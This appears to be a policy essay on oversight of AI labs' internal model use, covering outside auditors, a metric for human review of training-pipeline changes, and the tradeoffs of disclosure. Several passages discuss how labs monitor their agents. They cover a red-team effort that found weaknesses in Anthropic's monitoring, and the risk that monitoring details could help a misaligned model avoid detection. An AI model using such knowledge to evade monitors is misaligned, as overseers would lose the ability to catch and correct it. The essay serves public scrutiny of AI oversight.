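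Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

An auditor with real access could address the largest gap in the state laws by checking whether a company's summary matches what happens inside the company. But the companies will hire the auditors, who may be reluctant to upset the clients that pay them. The Accord is also voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Breaking a public promise can still have legal consequences, since California is suing OpenAI partly over what it told people about its testing. The public will learn what an auditor finds only if the company,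 the auditor or the government chooses to publish it.

### A number the laboratories could report

Charnock and colleagues list questions that laboratories should answer about the models they use for important internal work, such as AI research, safety testing and producing training data. Their list covers models that the company also sells, while Kwon and Casper's definition of internal deployment covers only models that nobody outside the company can use. That definition would exclude an Anthropic engineer's use of a Claude model that any customer can buy to build the next one. The broader definition used by Charnock and colleagues is better for examining who controls AI research.

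The questions range from how internal models differ from public ones to which uses the company forbids. Charnock and colleagues would prioritize four, including one that bears directly on delegation: what share of the changes to the company's training pipeline (the code and data processing that produce a new model) does a human expert review, and how?

Suppose a laboratory makes 2,000 changes to its pipeline in three months and experts review 1,400 of them. It reports that experts reviewed 70% of changes. In the next three months, AI agents help make 6,000 changes, and experts review 3,000. The share falls to 50%, even though experts reviewed more than twice as many changes as before. A few reports like this would show whether people were keeping up with the agents, which the share of code that AI writes cannot show.

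The figure would be easy to abuse. A doctor signed every PxDx refusal at Cigna, so Cigna would have scored 100% for human review. A laboratory could reach the same score by having tired engineers approve each change in a few seconds. It could also score highly by having them read hundreds of trivial changes and skip the one that matters. It helps to ask how the experts review changes, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that a later version could count the defects reviewers find. It would also be sensible to ask how long a typical review takes.

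The paper is ambivalent about making the answer public. An appendix says the figure might reveal gaps in oversight and raise safety concerns, so it may belong in private reports to regulators. Elsewhere, the paper lists public scrutiny of highly autonomous AI as a disadvantage of disclosure for a company. But the public needs this kind of information to put pressure on companies. A published figure of 50% would give customers, journalists and voters something specific to object to, perhaps for the first time.

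There is a reasonable case for keeping the figure private, at least at first. A company that fears a bad headline may add nominal human reviewers until the figure looks good, while one that reports confidentially has less reason to. Outside reviewers also tend to get more candid answers when they promise confidentiality. But this argument holds only if the official who receives the figure can check it and act on it, and neither California nor New York has set up a way to check it.

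### Secrets, security and racing

Companies have several objections to disclosing more about internal use, and some are stronger than others.

Trade secrets are a serious concern when a report would describe a new training method or how a company divides its computing power. Charnock and colleagues would have companies publish only general summaries and give the details to regulators or to evaluators who sign confidentiality agreements. Some facts could also become public after a delay. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the share of changes that people review, because knowing that the figure is 50% wouldn't help a rival build a better model.

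The security objection is strongest for details of how a company monitors its agents, because an attacker or a misaligned model could use them to avoid detection. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from everybody. David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic's staff had missed. Anthropic did not have to publish details of its defences to get this outside review.

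Disclosure might also make companies race. If one laboratory reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to automated research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. Charnock and colleagues think this risk is small if companies publish rounded or adjusted figures. This may understate the risk, because a laboratory that learns its rival has cut human review might cut its own to keep up. Companies might also compete to look more careful. There isn't much evidence either way, and rivals can already read METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving.

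A company that must publish whatever it finds may stop looking so hard. Private reporting reduces that temptation but makes it easier for the company to mislead. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. This is optimistic, because somebody would have to discover that a statement was false, and the penalties under SB 53 are limited. The largest fine for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that can face it, and a false statement is not a violation if the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

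### What METR could read

Anthropic has let METR read more than the public can. For an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the company shared existing internal documents and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation. METR has also read the private version of Anthropic's risk report on its July 2026 models, including the section on AI research discussed earlier.

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers another part of that report. Anthropic had said its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained the models to behave. METR called the report "far from adequate for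 confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The public now knows that the monitoring has weaknesses because METR published its review, but it doesn't know what they are. No law required Anthropic to show METR the examples, and Anthropic could refuse next time. California officials are entitled only to a summary that Anthropic writes.
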